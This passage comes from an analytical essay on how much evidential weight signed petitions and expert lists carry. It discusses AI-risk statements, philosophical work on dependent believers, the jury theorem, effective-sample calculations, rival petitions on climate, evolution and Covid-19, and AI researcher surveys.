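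The demand to wait for a scientific consensus on safety assumes that scientists can't yet promise to control superintelligence, and only the three researchers have professional knowledge of that. Rice and Mullen know more than the researchers do about whether rival states would obey a prohibition. None of the ten has special authority on public support, which is a political question. Sandman (2017), a specialist in communicating about risk, wrote that technical experts often claim such authority but don't deserve it. Bannon and Rice disagree about most things in politics, so the fact that both signed is some evidence that the demand appeals to both left and right, but not that superintelligence is dangerous.

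Prince Harry, will.i.am and the actor Stephen Fry have no expertise on the technical question. Fry still made a technical claim in Hardin's launch announcement, saying that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. The definition covers only how capable such a system is. AI researchers disagree about whether people could control it.

Famous prizes can mislead in the same way. The announcement advertises five Nobel laureates, and the four it names as laureates are the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the anti-nuclear campaigner Beatrice Fihn. Acemoğlu has studied how automation affects jobs and wages, and Fihn has worked on an international ban on a dangerous technology. Wilczek won his prize for work on the force that binds quarks and Mather won his for measuring radiation left over from the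 Big Bang, and neither subject has much to do with controlling an AI system.

### Goldman on followers

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, then learns that an expert believes it. If the expert accepts true claims of this kind 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, the expert's belief has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability to 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert has studied the question separately and agrees, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 = 16 and the probability rises to 94%.

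If the second person instead believes whatever the first believes, they would agree whether the claim was true or false. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 80%, even with a thousand such followers. Goldman compared them to the slavish disciples of a guru and showed that the same applies to less devoted followers. If someone adopts the first expert's view only 40% of the time, their agreement still adds nothing unless they are more likely to agree when the expert is right.

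An additional believer can therefore add evidence without being completely independent. Suppose the second person agrees with the first expert 90% of the time when the expert is right and 60% of the time when the expert is wrong. The ratio is then 4 × 1.5 = 6, and the probability is 86%. People can reach this partial independence by gathering their own evidence, or by looking for flaws in the expert's reasons and finding none. A researcher who signed the extinction statement after trying to refute Hinton adds evidence that one who signed because Hinton had signed does not, but the list of names doesn't show who did which.

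The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent unless there is a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have often learned from the same third person even if they have never influenced each other. He concluded that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group that mostly repeats its leaders. For example, he would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

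### The replies by Coady and Lackey

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argued that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and that it is sometimes reasonable to give weight to how many people hold a view. The philosophers Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the argument with a weather forecast. A meteorologist predicts a cold day, and several sensible people who know the meteorologist's record believe the forecast. They can be good judges of meteorologists even if they couldn't forecast the weather well themselves. Somebody who has never heard of the meteorologist learns from them that the forecast is worth trusting.

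Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, found this persuasive and applied it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for the conclusion that people are warming the planet, they can tell good work in their field from bad, so their trust in those colleagues gives a layperson a reason to trust them too.

A reader who is unsure whether an expert is reliable can learn a limited amount from that expert's followers. Suppose the expert is equally likely to be as reliable as in the earlier example or no better than a coin toss. The expert's word then raises the probability of the claim from 50% to only 65%. If enough well-informed people trust the expert, the reader can become almost sure that the expert is reliable, and the probability rises towards 80%. It can't go any higher, however many followers there are, because their trust is evidence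 only about the expert's reliability.

Followers also need to be good at judging the relevant skill. Machine-learning researchers can judge Hinton's work on neural networks very well. If they trust him because of that work on how governments and companies would handle dangerous AI, they are relying on his record in a different subject. Coady's argument therefore supports counting their agreement more on the technical claims than on the social ones.

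Jennifer Lackey defended dependent believers on different grounds in 2013. *Belief Dependence*, by Barnett, illustrates Lackey's view with three students in a logic exam. Beth and Chad give the same answer and Anna gives a different one, but Chad copied his from Beth. Lackey points out that Chad may have checked the answer, or at least considered whether Beth was good at logic before copying her. Either would make their shared answer somewhat more credible, so Chad's opinion should count. She agrees that his opinion adds nothing if he would have copied anyone, but she thinks this is because he formed it irrationally, not because it depends on Beth's.

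Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn tells the sex of a chicken by how it moves its head, and millions of other people tell by how it struts. Both methods are 90% accurate, everyone has equally good evidence for their own method, and nobody misapplies one. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely, because the millions are reporting one result of one method. Anyone who knew what one of them thought could have predicted the rest with certainty, and in Barnett's view such agreement is worth no more than a single opinion.

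Barnett's example is a problem for lists of AI experts even if no signer copied another. Many signers may have carefully considered the same argument, and if it has a subtle flaw, they will all have missed it for the same reason. But researchers don't apply an argument as mechanically as Barnett's chicken-sexers apply their method. Each of them might have noticed the flaw, so their agreement counts for more than a single opinion.

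### The jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting the judgement of large groups. His jury theorem applies to a group that votes on a yes-or-no question. If the members judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

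For example, if each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time, because the members make different mistakes, which mostly cancel out. But if each member is slightly worse than chance and is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

When people don't judge independently, their mistakes stop cancelling out. If the other 100 members copy one member, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as that one person. The same is true if only 50 copy that member and the other 50 judge for themselves, because the bloc has 51 of the 101 votes and always wins.

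The theorem also requires the number of votes on each side, and a signed statement shows only the votes in favour. If equally reliable people vote independently, the strength of the evidence depends on how many more votes one side has than the other. A vote of 350 to 340 is as strong evidence as a vote of 10 to 0. Nobody knows how many experts would have voted against the extinction statement, so one can't use the theorem to work out how likely the statement is to be right.

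Independence doesn't make people reliable. If two people each answer a question by tossing a coin, their answers are independent, but their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Wright (2024) argues in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that statistical independence alone can't make a group of experts more reliable. In his account, a group benefits when its members can challenge a hypothesis from many different viewpoints before accepting it. The signers of the extinction statement include economists, physicists, philosophers and pandemic scientists, according to the Center for AI Safety, so the range of viewpoints is wide. But most of them received a finished sentence and could only accept or refuse it, and the list doesn't show whether they used their different knowledge to test it.

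### How many judgements 350 names are worth

A formula from statistics shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of a large group. Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). A ρ of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they all make the same error. If one averages the estimates, the result is as accurate as the average of

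n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. This is the effective number of judgements. With 350 people and a ρ of 0.01, it is 350 / 4.49, or about 78. With a ρ of 0.1, it is 350 / 35.9, or about 10.

The drop is so large because averaging reduces only the errors that people don't share. Suppose each estimate is typically wrong by 10 points, and a tenth of the variance of that error comes from something everyone has read, so ρ is 0.1. If the 350 errors were independent, the average would typically be wrong by about half a point. With the shared error, it is typically wrong by about 3.2 points, and adding a million people who had read the same thing would barely improve it.

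The table applies the formula to groups as large as four of the lists.

| Names | As many as | If ρ is 0.01 | If ρ is 0.1 | If ρ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Authors of the 2026 paper on automated AI research | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| 350 | Extinction statement on its release | 78 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,134 | Pacing the Frontier on its first day | 92 | 10 | 3 |
| 33,705 | Pause letter in February 2026 | 100 | 10 | 3 |

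However many people sign, the effective number of independent judgements can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 if ρ is 0.01 and 10 if ρ is 0.1. With a ρ of 0.1, the 22 authors count as about seven independent judgements, and 33,705 signers count as about ten. For judging whether a claim is true, how its signers formed their views therefore matters much more than how many there are.

No one has measured ρ for these lists. That would require asking the signers many related questions with known answers and seeing how often they made the same mistakes. The formula assumes that every pair of signers is equally correlated, but two colleagues probably share more errors than two strangers. It also treats the estimates as a fair sample, but people who overestimate a risk are more likely to sign a warning about it, which can push the average up even if ρ is 0.

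### Why signers' errors may be correlated

Organisers tend to recruit people they know, and those people often know one another. Of the first fifty signatories on the Center for AI Safety's page, 14 give their employer as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (including DeepMind). The fifty also include three doctoral supervisors and a former student of each: Hinton and Sutskever, Bengio and Ian Goodfellow, and Song and Hendrycks.

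People with such links can still disagree. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory after his doctorate but rejects the warning. The correlation between the judgements of researchers with similar backgrounds is therefore well below 1, though it could easily be above 0.1.

Shared arguments probably matter more than personal ties. Many people who worry about AI first came across the arguments for worrying in a few books and essays, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandman says most expert opinion in any field is second-hand, because experts who haven't read the key studies rely on what other experts say about them. Second-hand opinion is more likely among AI scientists whose research isn't about safety. They might sign because of a talk or a conversation.

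Organisers also display the most famous names first. The extinction statement's page begins with Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so anyone who considered signing after its release knew whom they would be joining. This could produce what economists call an information cascade, which Coady also discusses. Suppose each researcher forms a private impression of whether a claim is true, and these impressions are right 70% of the time. The first two researchers have favourable impressions and sign. The third has an unfavourable one, but infers from the signatures that the first two had favourable impressions, and signs as well. Everyone after that is in the same position, so the list grows to hundreds of names but reflects the impressions of only two people. If the claim is false, the chance that both of them were misled is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

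A signed statement encourages cascades because people deciding whether to sign can see who signed but not who refused. Ten researchers may have declined before the third person signed, and the list would not show their doubts. But real researchers have more evidence than a single impression, and many had formed a view of AI risk before anyone asked them to sign, so a pure cascade is unlikely.

The essay *Trusting Expert Consensus* suggests, as a rough test, discounting experts' opinions if one could have predicted them solely from facts unrelated to whether the claim is true. An employer's attitude is partly such a fact. Anthropic's staff were far more likely than OpenAI's to sign Pacing the Frontier, so knowing where someone works helps predict whether they signed, though not well, since most of Anthropic's staff had not signed either.

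Different lists also overlap, so they are not fully separate warnings, and adding them together counts some people more than once. Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Superintelligence Statement. Ekō and the Future of Life Institute both collected signatures for the Superintelligence Statement and endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

### Callard's case against petitions

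Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thinks philosophers shouldn't sign petitions even when they agree with them. She argued this in The New York Times in August 2019, after someone had asked her to sign a petition against deplatforming philosophers for their views on sex and gender. She defines a petition as an argument for a position followed by a list of people who endorse it (quoted in The Faculty Lounge's *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?*, 2019). The names are there to persuade readers over and above the argument, and she thinks philosophers should not try to persuade anyone in that way. "Our job is to persuade by argument, not by wielding influence," she wrote. *Philosophers Reason, and Reject Belief Imposition* (Piippo, 2019) quotes this line with approval.

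She considered whether it helps if the names belong to authorities. In a passage that UO Matters (2019) reproduced, she accepted that curious people seek out experts, but only because an expert can answer their questions. She wrote that a whole arsenal of experts is "about as conducive to conversation as a firing squad".

Her objection applies especially to the extinction statement, which gives no argument, so a reader who doubts it can examine only the signatories' names.

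Her Chicago colleague Jerry Coyne, a biologist, wrote in *Philosopher: Do not sign petitions* (2019) that he understood her position but thought it was wrong. Others said she had misunderstood what petitions are for. A commenter at UO Matters replied that people sign them to draw attention to an argument. The Center for AI Safety said it wanted something similar, to make a worry easier to discuss. If readers go on to study the arguments, the names have not harmed their reasoning.

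Another reply is that many petitions address people who aren't having an argument. In the discussion of *A Reply to Agnes Callard*, a participant asked what made Callard think that The New York Times, then the target of a petition, was arguing. A newspaper or a government may ignore a good argument and still respond to a thousand signatures. The Outline's complaint was nearly the opposite of Callard's. It called petitions "simply not political enough" because signers ask for something they have no power to insist on. These replies defend petitions as a way to apply pressure, but they give no reason to treat the number of signatures as evidence that the petition is right.

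Callard's standard is also hard to apply outside philosophy. Two philosophers can usually follow each other's arguments, but a minister can't check a technical claim about neural networks and has to trust somebody. Goldman thought that laypeople can learn something by watching experts argue. If Hinton could answer every objection LeCun raised, and LeCun could not answer Hinton's, that would give the minister some evidence that Hinton understood the question better. It would not be conclusive, because a quick and polished speaker can seem better informed than they are.

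## Rival petitions in climate science, evolution, Covid-19 and AI

Scientists were signing petitions on disputed questions long before the extinction statement, and their opponents often collected signatures too. For climate change, surveys of researchers and studies of their publications also show what the field thinks, so one can compare that with what the signatures alone would suggest.

### The Oregon Petition

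In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small research group founded by the biochemist Arthur Robinson, began collecting signatures against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Its petition says there is no convincing evidence that these gases are causing, or will in the foreseeable future cause, "catastrophic heating of the Earth's atmosphere". The organisers listed 31,487 signers in October 2016, including 9,029 with doctorates, according to Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?*.

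The organisers argue on their question-and-answer page, which Ocean Girl by the Boardwalk (2014) reproduces, that if American scientists have a consensus, the "very large number" of signers demonstrates that it is against the hypothesis of human-caused warming. They also say that only the project's resources limited the total, which would be much higher with more money for printing and postage. This undermines their argument, because a total that depends on the postage budget mostly measures how many people received the petition.

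Anyone with a bachelor's degree or higher in an appropriate scientific field could sign the OISM petition. Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* counted 10.6 million people who had earned such degrees in the United States since 1970, so about 0.3% of them signed. Scholars and Rogues' *Federal employment data shows OISM climate change denying petition project tiny minority* (2015) instead used the 7.2 million people employed in the eligible fields, which raises the share to 0.4%. Only 12% of the signers had a degree in earth, environmental or atmospheric science.

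Both critics correctly called the signers a tiny minority. But the other 99.7% of graduates had not said they disagreed, and most had probably never seen the petition. On this evidence alone, anywhere from 0.3% to 100% of eligible graduates could have agreed with it. The organisers were therefore wrong to claim that they had demonstrated a consensus, but the critics' figure doesn't show that there was a consensus on the other side.

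Surveys provide that evidence. *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) cites a 2009 survey by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, which 3,146 earth scientists answered. Of those who actively published climate research, 97% said human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. A second survey, of authors in journals that feature climate research, found similar support. Here too, the results depend on who is surveyed. A reader commenting on Anderegg and colleagues' paper recalled a poll, published in the same journal as Doran and Zimmerman's, in which only 47% of petroleum geologists thought people were warming the planet.

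The survey and the petition covered different questions. A scientist who thinks human activity is warming the planet, but not catastrophically, could belong to the 97% and also sign the petition. The survey therefore contradicts the organisers' claims about their list more directly than it contradicts the petition's text.

There was also some doubt about the names. Snopes reports that critics managed to add characters from *Star Wars* and the pop singer Geri Halliwell, listed as "Dr." The organisers had sent out the petition with an article that looked like a paper from the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and a covering letter by a former president of the academy. The academy announced that it had nothing to do with the petition, but some people may have signed because they thought it did.

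In 2001 Scientific American took a random sample of 30 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science, and could identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only one of these was an active climate researcher. Six would no longer sign it, three did not remember it, five did not answer and one had died. About a third of the 17 who gave a clear answer had therefore withdrawn their support. The sample is small, but following it up gave readers more information about the signers than thousands more signatures would have.

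### Classifying climate researchers by what they signed

Anderegg and colleagues used signed statements to sort researchers into two groups, and then compared the groups' scientific work. This was a better use of the statements than counting which side had more names.

The first group, the "convinced", accepted that human emissions had caused much of the warming of the previous half-century. It consisted of people who had signed one of four statements calling for action, plus the contributors to the physical science volume of the 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The "unconvinced" had signed statements that expressed doubt. According to The Journalist's Resource, the two groups had 1,372 researchers in total, 908 of whom had published at least 20 papers on climate. Anderegg and colleagues used Google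 Scholar to count how much each person had published and how often others cited their work.

According to the summary in Discover's *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, 97–98% of the most active researchers were convinced that humans are causing climate change. Only one of the top fifty was unconvinced. On average, the unconvinced researchers had less expertise and prominence in climate science.

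The statements separated the two groups well. Only three of the 1,372 people were in both, and two of those had mistakenly signed a statement they did not support. Rival petitions in other fields do not always divide people this clearly.

Critics objected that nobody had asked the IPCC contributors for their opinion. Of the 619 contributors, 117 had signed a statement on the convinced side, one had signed a statement on the unconvinced side, and about 500 had signed nothing. Anderegg and colleagues assumed, plausibly, that people who rejected the report's main conclusion would have withdrawn from it. They got similar results when they left out everyone who had not signed a statement.

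Another objection was that many climate scientists had neither signed anything nor worked on the report. Some employers forbid staff to sign public statements, and some scientists refuse on principle. Suppose 900 of 1,000 researchers are convinced, and half of those 900 have stated their view publicly, but only a tenth of the other 100 have. The study would then count 450 convinced researchers and 10 unconvinced ones, or 98% to 2%, when the true split is 90% to 10%. Anderegg and colleagues accepted that their data could not show what silent researchers thought, and relied on the two surveys for that. The 97% is credible because the surveys agree with the signatures.

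One researcher complained that the study had classified him by a statement he signed in 1992. Anderegg and colleagues replied that reclassifying him would only strengthen their result, because the top fifty would then include no unconvinced researchers. He had still pointed to a weakness in the method, since people can change their minds after signing a statement.

Others suspected that journals had suppressed papers by sceptics, making their publication records look worse than they should. Anderegg and colleagues answered that nobody had produced data to support this. They added that 30% of a sample of the unconvinced had no known doctorate in a natural science, compared with about 5% of a sample of the wider field. This is a reason to expect fewer papers from the unconvinced even if journals were fair, but it doesn't rule out some unfairness.

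The method only works when signers can be identified. Jim Prall, one of Anderegg's co-authors, lists the Oregon Petition among the public petitions in his catalogue *Climate petitions and open letters* because its organisers posted names without affiliations or credentials.

### Evolution and the scientists named Steve

In 2001 the Discovery Institute, which promotes the idea that an intelligent designer shaped living things, placed an advertisement headed *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism*. The signers said they were sceptical that random mutation and natural selection could explain the complexity of life, and wanted people to examine the evidence carefully. The makers of a television series on evolution had said that "virtually every reputable scientist in the world" supported the theory, and the institute presented its 105 signers as proof that this was false. But 105 signers are too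 few to refute a claim about virtually every scientist.

The "dissent from Darwinism" statement had 1,043 signatories by February 2019, according to The College Fix's *More than 1,000 scientists sign 'dissent from Darwinism' statement*. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American nonprofit that defends the teaching of evolution, could easily have collected several thousand signatures on the other side. NCSE's *Project Steve* explains that it chose not to because it "did not wish to mislead the public" into thinking that the number of signatures decides the question. Instead, it asked only scientists named Steve to sign a statement supporting evolution, in honour of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. Variants of the name, such as Stephanie, Esteban and the Finnish Tapani, were also eligible.

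The joke includes a method of estimating how many scientists agree. NCSE's *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions* gives the figures.

1. About 1.6% of males and 0.4% of females in the United States have a first name that qualifies, which is about 1% of the population.
2. If the same is true of scientists who accept evolution, there are about 100 of them for every Steve among them.
3. The first 220 Steves to sign therefore imply at least 22,000 scientists who agree, and the 1,500 who had signed by February 2025 imply at least 150,000.

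These are minimum figures because plenty of Steves who accept evolution will not have heard of the project or bothered to sign.

The most important assumption is that a person's first name is unrelated to their view of evolution, which is plausible. Steves may be keener to sign than other scientists would be, because the joke is about them, but this doesn't invalidate the estimate, which is of how many scientists agree, not how many would have signed an ordinary petition. The minimum gets closer to the true number as more of the Steves who agree sign.

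The assumption that 1% of scientists are called Steve is less safe. If 70% of scientists were men, the share would be 1.24% (0.7 × 1.6% + 0.3 × 0.4%). Each signer would then represent about 81 scientists, and 1,500 signers would represent about 121,000. The name is also more common in some generations than in others, and some signers live outside the United States, where the census figures don't apply. The signatures have accumulated over more than twenty years, so some signers will have retired or died.

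The Discovery Institute's 105 original signers include one Steve, the philosopher of science Stephen C. Meyer, which is consistent with the 1% figure, though the sample is small. At that rate, a list of 1,043 signers should include about ten. If the two views were equally common among scientists, Steves who accept evolution would have to be more than a hundred times as likely to sign their statement as scientists who doubt evolution are to sign theirs.

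The Discovery Institute thinks many doubters keep quiet. In its *Skepticism about Darwinian evolution grows*, the biologist Douglas Axe says that every scientist should be sceptical and that most won't admit it because of peer pressure. Some doubters probably do stay silent for that reason. But their silence can't show how many there are, and a campaigner for any cause could use the same argument to explain away a shortage of signatures.

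Project Steve estimates a number of people, not a share. If the target population were a million scientists, 150,000 would be only 15% of it. Calculating the share requires an estimate of the field's size, which can't be worked out from first names. The method does show that 1,043 names is a small number for a population that large.

The signatories of the two lists also differ in expertise. The mathematician David Bailey compared the lists in April 2012, when there were 1,202 Steves and 840 dissenters. By his count, 59% of the Steves had a doctorate or a job in a field closely related to evolution, such as genetics or palaeontology, compared with 31% of the dissenters.

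A biologist could accept both texts, agreeing with the Steves that natural selection is "a major mechanism" of evolution while doubting that selection and random mutation explain all of life's complexity. A participant in the forum discussion *1,000 Scientists Sign Up to Dissent from Darwin* wrote that most evolutionary biologists could have signed the Dissent on its wording, but would not because of its subtext. If so, people who decline to sign are partly judging the organisers, and the Dissent would have drawn a different number of signatures if a university biology department had published the same two sentences.

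### Two statements on Covid-19

In October 2020, before any vaccine was widely available, two groups of scientists published opposing advice on the pandemic. The Great Barrington Declaration, by Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, recommended "focused protection". People at low risk would live normally and build up immunity by catching the virus, while governments did more to protect people at high risk. Lenzer's BMJ report, *Covid-19*, said almost 6,300 doctors and public health scientists had signed the declaration within two days.

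The John Snow Memorandum, published in The Lancet on 14 October, argued that controlling the spread of the virus was the best way to protect societies and economies until vaccines and treatments arrived (text reproduced in Vanishing Mediator, 2020). It and the Declaration really were rivals, because a person could hardly follow both recommendations, even if they agreed with the Declaration that lockdowns were harming children and with the Memorandum that the virus had to be contained.

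A copy of the *Great Barrington Declaration* (2023) held by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry shows about 937,000 signatures, over 130 times the count of more than 6,900 on *The John Snow Memorandum*. Anyone could sign the Declaration, but the Memorandum's organisers asked only scientists, researchers and health professionals to sign. In April 2021, 93% of the Declaration's signers were "concerned citizens". Without them it had about 56,000 names, eight times as many as the Memorandum. Without medical practitioners as well, it had 13,796, twice as many. These ratios are all rough because the counts come from different dates and the professional categories don't match exactly.

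Readers could check few of the Declaration's names because its website gave names and affiliations for only 443 of the 13,796 medical and public health scientists, about 3%.

### Ioannidis's comparison of the signers

John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his research on unreliable science, tried to find out whether the Declaration was a minority view among experts, as its opponents said. His *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow*, published in BMJ Open in February 2022, compared the Declaration's 47 original signers with the Memorandum's 34. He counted how many were among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field, or among the top 100,000 across all fields, taking account of each person's share of the authorship. He found that 21 of the Declaration's signers (45%) and 15 of the Memorandum's (44%) were highly cited.

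In April 2021, all 34 original signers of the John Snow Memorandum had personal Twitter accounts, with a median of 31,600 followers, while only 19 of the Great Barrington Declaration's 47 original signers had one. Ioannidis suggested that the Memorandum's "Twitter firepower" may have created the impression that most knowledgeable scientists supported it, and concluded that the Declaration was clearly not a fringe view.

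He also calculated a "Kardashian index" for the signers with more than 50,000 followers. The index divides a scientist's followers by the number expected from their citations, which is 43.3 × C^0.32 for a scientist with C citations. Someone with 10,000 citations should have about 825 followers, so 82,500 followers would give an index of 100. The inventor of the index called anyone above 5 a "Science Kardashian". These signers scored between 363 and 2,569.

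Orac (2022), in *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian*, objected that the index was created to satirize scientists' obsession with citation counts, and that neither Ioannidis nor his reviewers had noticed. This is embarrassing for the paper, but it doesn't affect the main comparison, because the gap in followers is just as clear without the index. Skepchick's *COVID Lockdowns* (2022) complained that Ioannidis had ranked the signers' fame instead of comparing outcomes in countries with and without strict measures. That would be a better way to judge the policies, but it wouldn't show what scientists thought of them.

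The main problem is that the study can't answer its question, because the share of a list's signers who are eminent doesn't show what share of eminent scientists agree with the list. Suppose 10,000 highly cited scientists have an opinion on the two strategies, and only 500 of them prefer the first. The organisers on that side need to find just 21 of the 500, so both lists could look equally distinguished even though 95% of the highly cited scientists prefer the second strategy.

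High citation counts don't show relevant expertise. Among the highly cited original signers, only the Great Barrington Declaration had specialists in philosophy, meteorology and cardiology, and only the John Snow Memorandum had specialists in virology and tropical medicine. Ioannidis also drew 30 names at random from a longer list of signers for each document. Five of the Declaration's 30 were highly cited scientists, compared with three of the Memorandum's, a difference he noted could easily be due to chance.

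The American Institute for Economic Research, which had hosted the Declaration's launch, used the study to defend it. The institute quoted the finding that the percentage of highly cited scientists was "modestly higher" for the Declaration, but left out the rest of the sentence, in which Ioannidis said the difference could have been due to chance.

Two days before the Declaration was signed, Ioannidis (2020) had himself warned in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* that scientists can use petitions to take a stand on ethical questions but not to prove scientific claims. He cited a survey he and a colleague had done of people who signed a call to abandon the term "statistical significance". Several had not read the text before it was published, many disagreed with parts of it, and most had recently used the methods it condemned. He added that junior researchers may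 sign because a senior colleague has asked them to.

He said in the same article that he declined to sign letters claiming to settle scientific matters. He did not sign the Declaration either, but Respectful Insolence's *John Ioannidis attacks The BMJ as biased about COVID-19 in a preprint* (2024), a very hostile account, says this was not because he disagreed with its premise. Anyone who counted him as an opponent because his name was missing would have been wrong.

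### AI letters that answer different questions

Seven weeks after the extinction statement, BCS, the British professional body for computing, released a letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'". Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'* that the letter had more than 1,370 signers, most of them in the United Kingdom. The letter says AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and will do a great deal of good if people make the right choices about how to develop and use it. Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, said the letter showed that "the tech community" did not believe in the nightmare scenario.

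Parmar made the same inference as Tegmark, who said that experts want to ban superintelligence. The BCS letter had almost four times as many names as the extinction statement had on its first day, but this doesn't show that experts reject the risk by four to one. The Center for AI Safety listed only signatories who met its threshold of standing, while BCS gathered business founders, chief executives and academics for a letter about technology and professional standards.

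Some people could have signed both texts, even though the two look like direct opposites. Schneier, who signed the extinction statement without believing in the risk of extinction, might also have accepted the British letter's main claim. So might someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks that is too low to call a threat but high enough to justify precautions. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could not honestly have signed both. The British letter also calls for strong regulation, international collaboration and a code of conduct, which many people who fear extinction want too.

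The BCS letter has more in common with the pause letter. BCS called a pause unrealistic, but few of the pause letter signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had expected one. Vardi, who signed the pause letter but rejected talk of doomsday, would have found much to agree with in the BCS letter.

Two AI letters came out in July 2026: *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July, and *Pacing the Frontier*, which followed on 28 July. The first defends open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Willison reports that Microsoft organised it, that 235 companies and other organisations signed it, and that it seemed designed to discourage the US government from restricting such models on safety grounds. Its signers argue that relying on a few closed models concentrates risk, and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in open ones.

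OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and also endorsed Pacing the Frontier, which its chief scientist, Pachocki, signed. Its support for both is hard to explain if the first letter was the industry's case against caution and the second was its employees' reply. A person can consistently want today's models to be freely available and want governments to be able to slow automated AI research later. But a slowdown would be harder to enforce if the most capable models were open, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

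Anthropic endorsed Pacing the Frontier but did not sign the open-weights letter. Three days after the letter's date, Anthropic published its own position, saying it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It also asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), while the letter defends distillation as a normal technique. Anthropic may therefore have objected only to the passage on distillation, so its absence from the signatories is poor evidence that it opposes open models.

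Comparing the lengths of these two lists is meaningless because the 235 signatures come from organisations and the 1,324 on Pacing the Frontier come from individuals. A company's signature records a decision by its management, and its employees may be divided.

### When a minority has the longer list

Even when opposing petitions seek signatures from the same kind of people, the side with fewer supporters can easily collect more names. Suppose a field has 20,000 researchers, of whom 18,000 think a technology is safe and 2,000 think it is dangerous. The majority sees no urgent need for a petition, but a few of its members start one anyway. It reaches 5% of the 18,000, and a third of those sign, giving 300 names. The minority is alarmed and well organised. Its petition reaches 60% of the 2,000, and half of those sign, giving 600 names.

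In this example, the researchers who think the technology is dangerous are a ninth as numerous as those who think it is safe, but they sign at 18 times the rate, so their list is twice as long. A newspaper would report that twice as many researchers think the technology is dangerous as think it is safe, although nine out of ten think it is safe. A better campaign by the larger side could instead make its opponents look even rarer than they were.

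People who are worried usually have more reason to organise than people who aren't, which suggests that warnings tend to attract more signatures than reassurances. This is at most a tendency, because the reassuring British letter had nearly four times as many names as the extinction statement. To compare the two opinions, an organiser could show both texts to the same researchers and record who accepted, rejected or didn't respond to each.

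## Surveys of AI researchers compared with signed statements

Suppose the town council writes to 1,000 randomly chosen adults and asks whether they object to moving the market. Of the 400 who reply, 80 object and 320 don't. The baker's sheet has almost four times as many objectors, but the council, unlike the baker, also knows how many people don't object and how many didn't reply.

The council still has to guess what the other 600 think. Surveys of AI researchers have a worse version of this problem, because usually 85% or more of the people they contact don't answer. The results also depend heavily on the wording of the questions and which researchers receive them.

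### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which ran in October, less than five months after the extinction statement was released. The survey team collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, a response rate of 15%.

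Almost all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. In one, AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question had three versions, and each person saw one at random.

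| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad result, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

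A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, not that they agreed on 5%. The means are much higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high answers.

The answers about losing control are inconsistent with the others. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet people who estimated this risk gave a higher average answer (19.4%) than those who estimated the risk from AI advances in general (16.2%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine.

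The medians make this wording effect look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Here the median doubled, although the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%.

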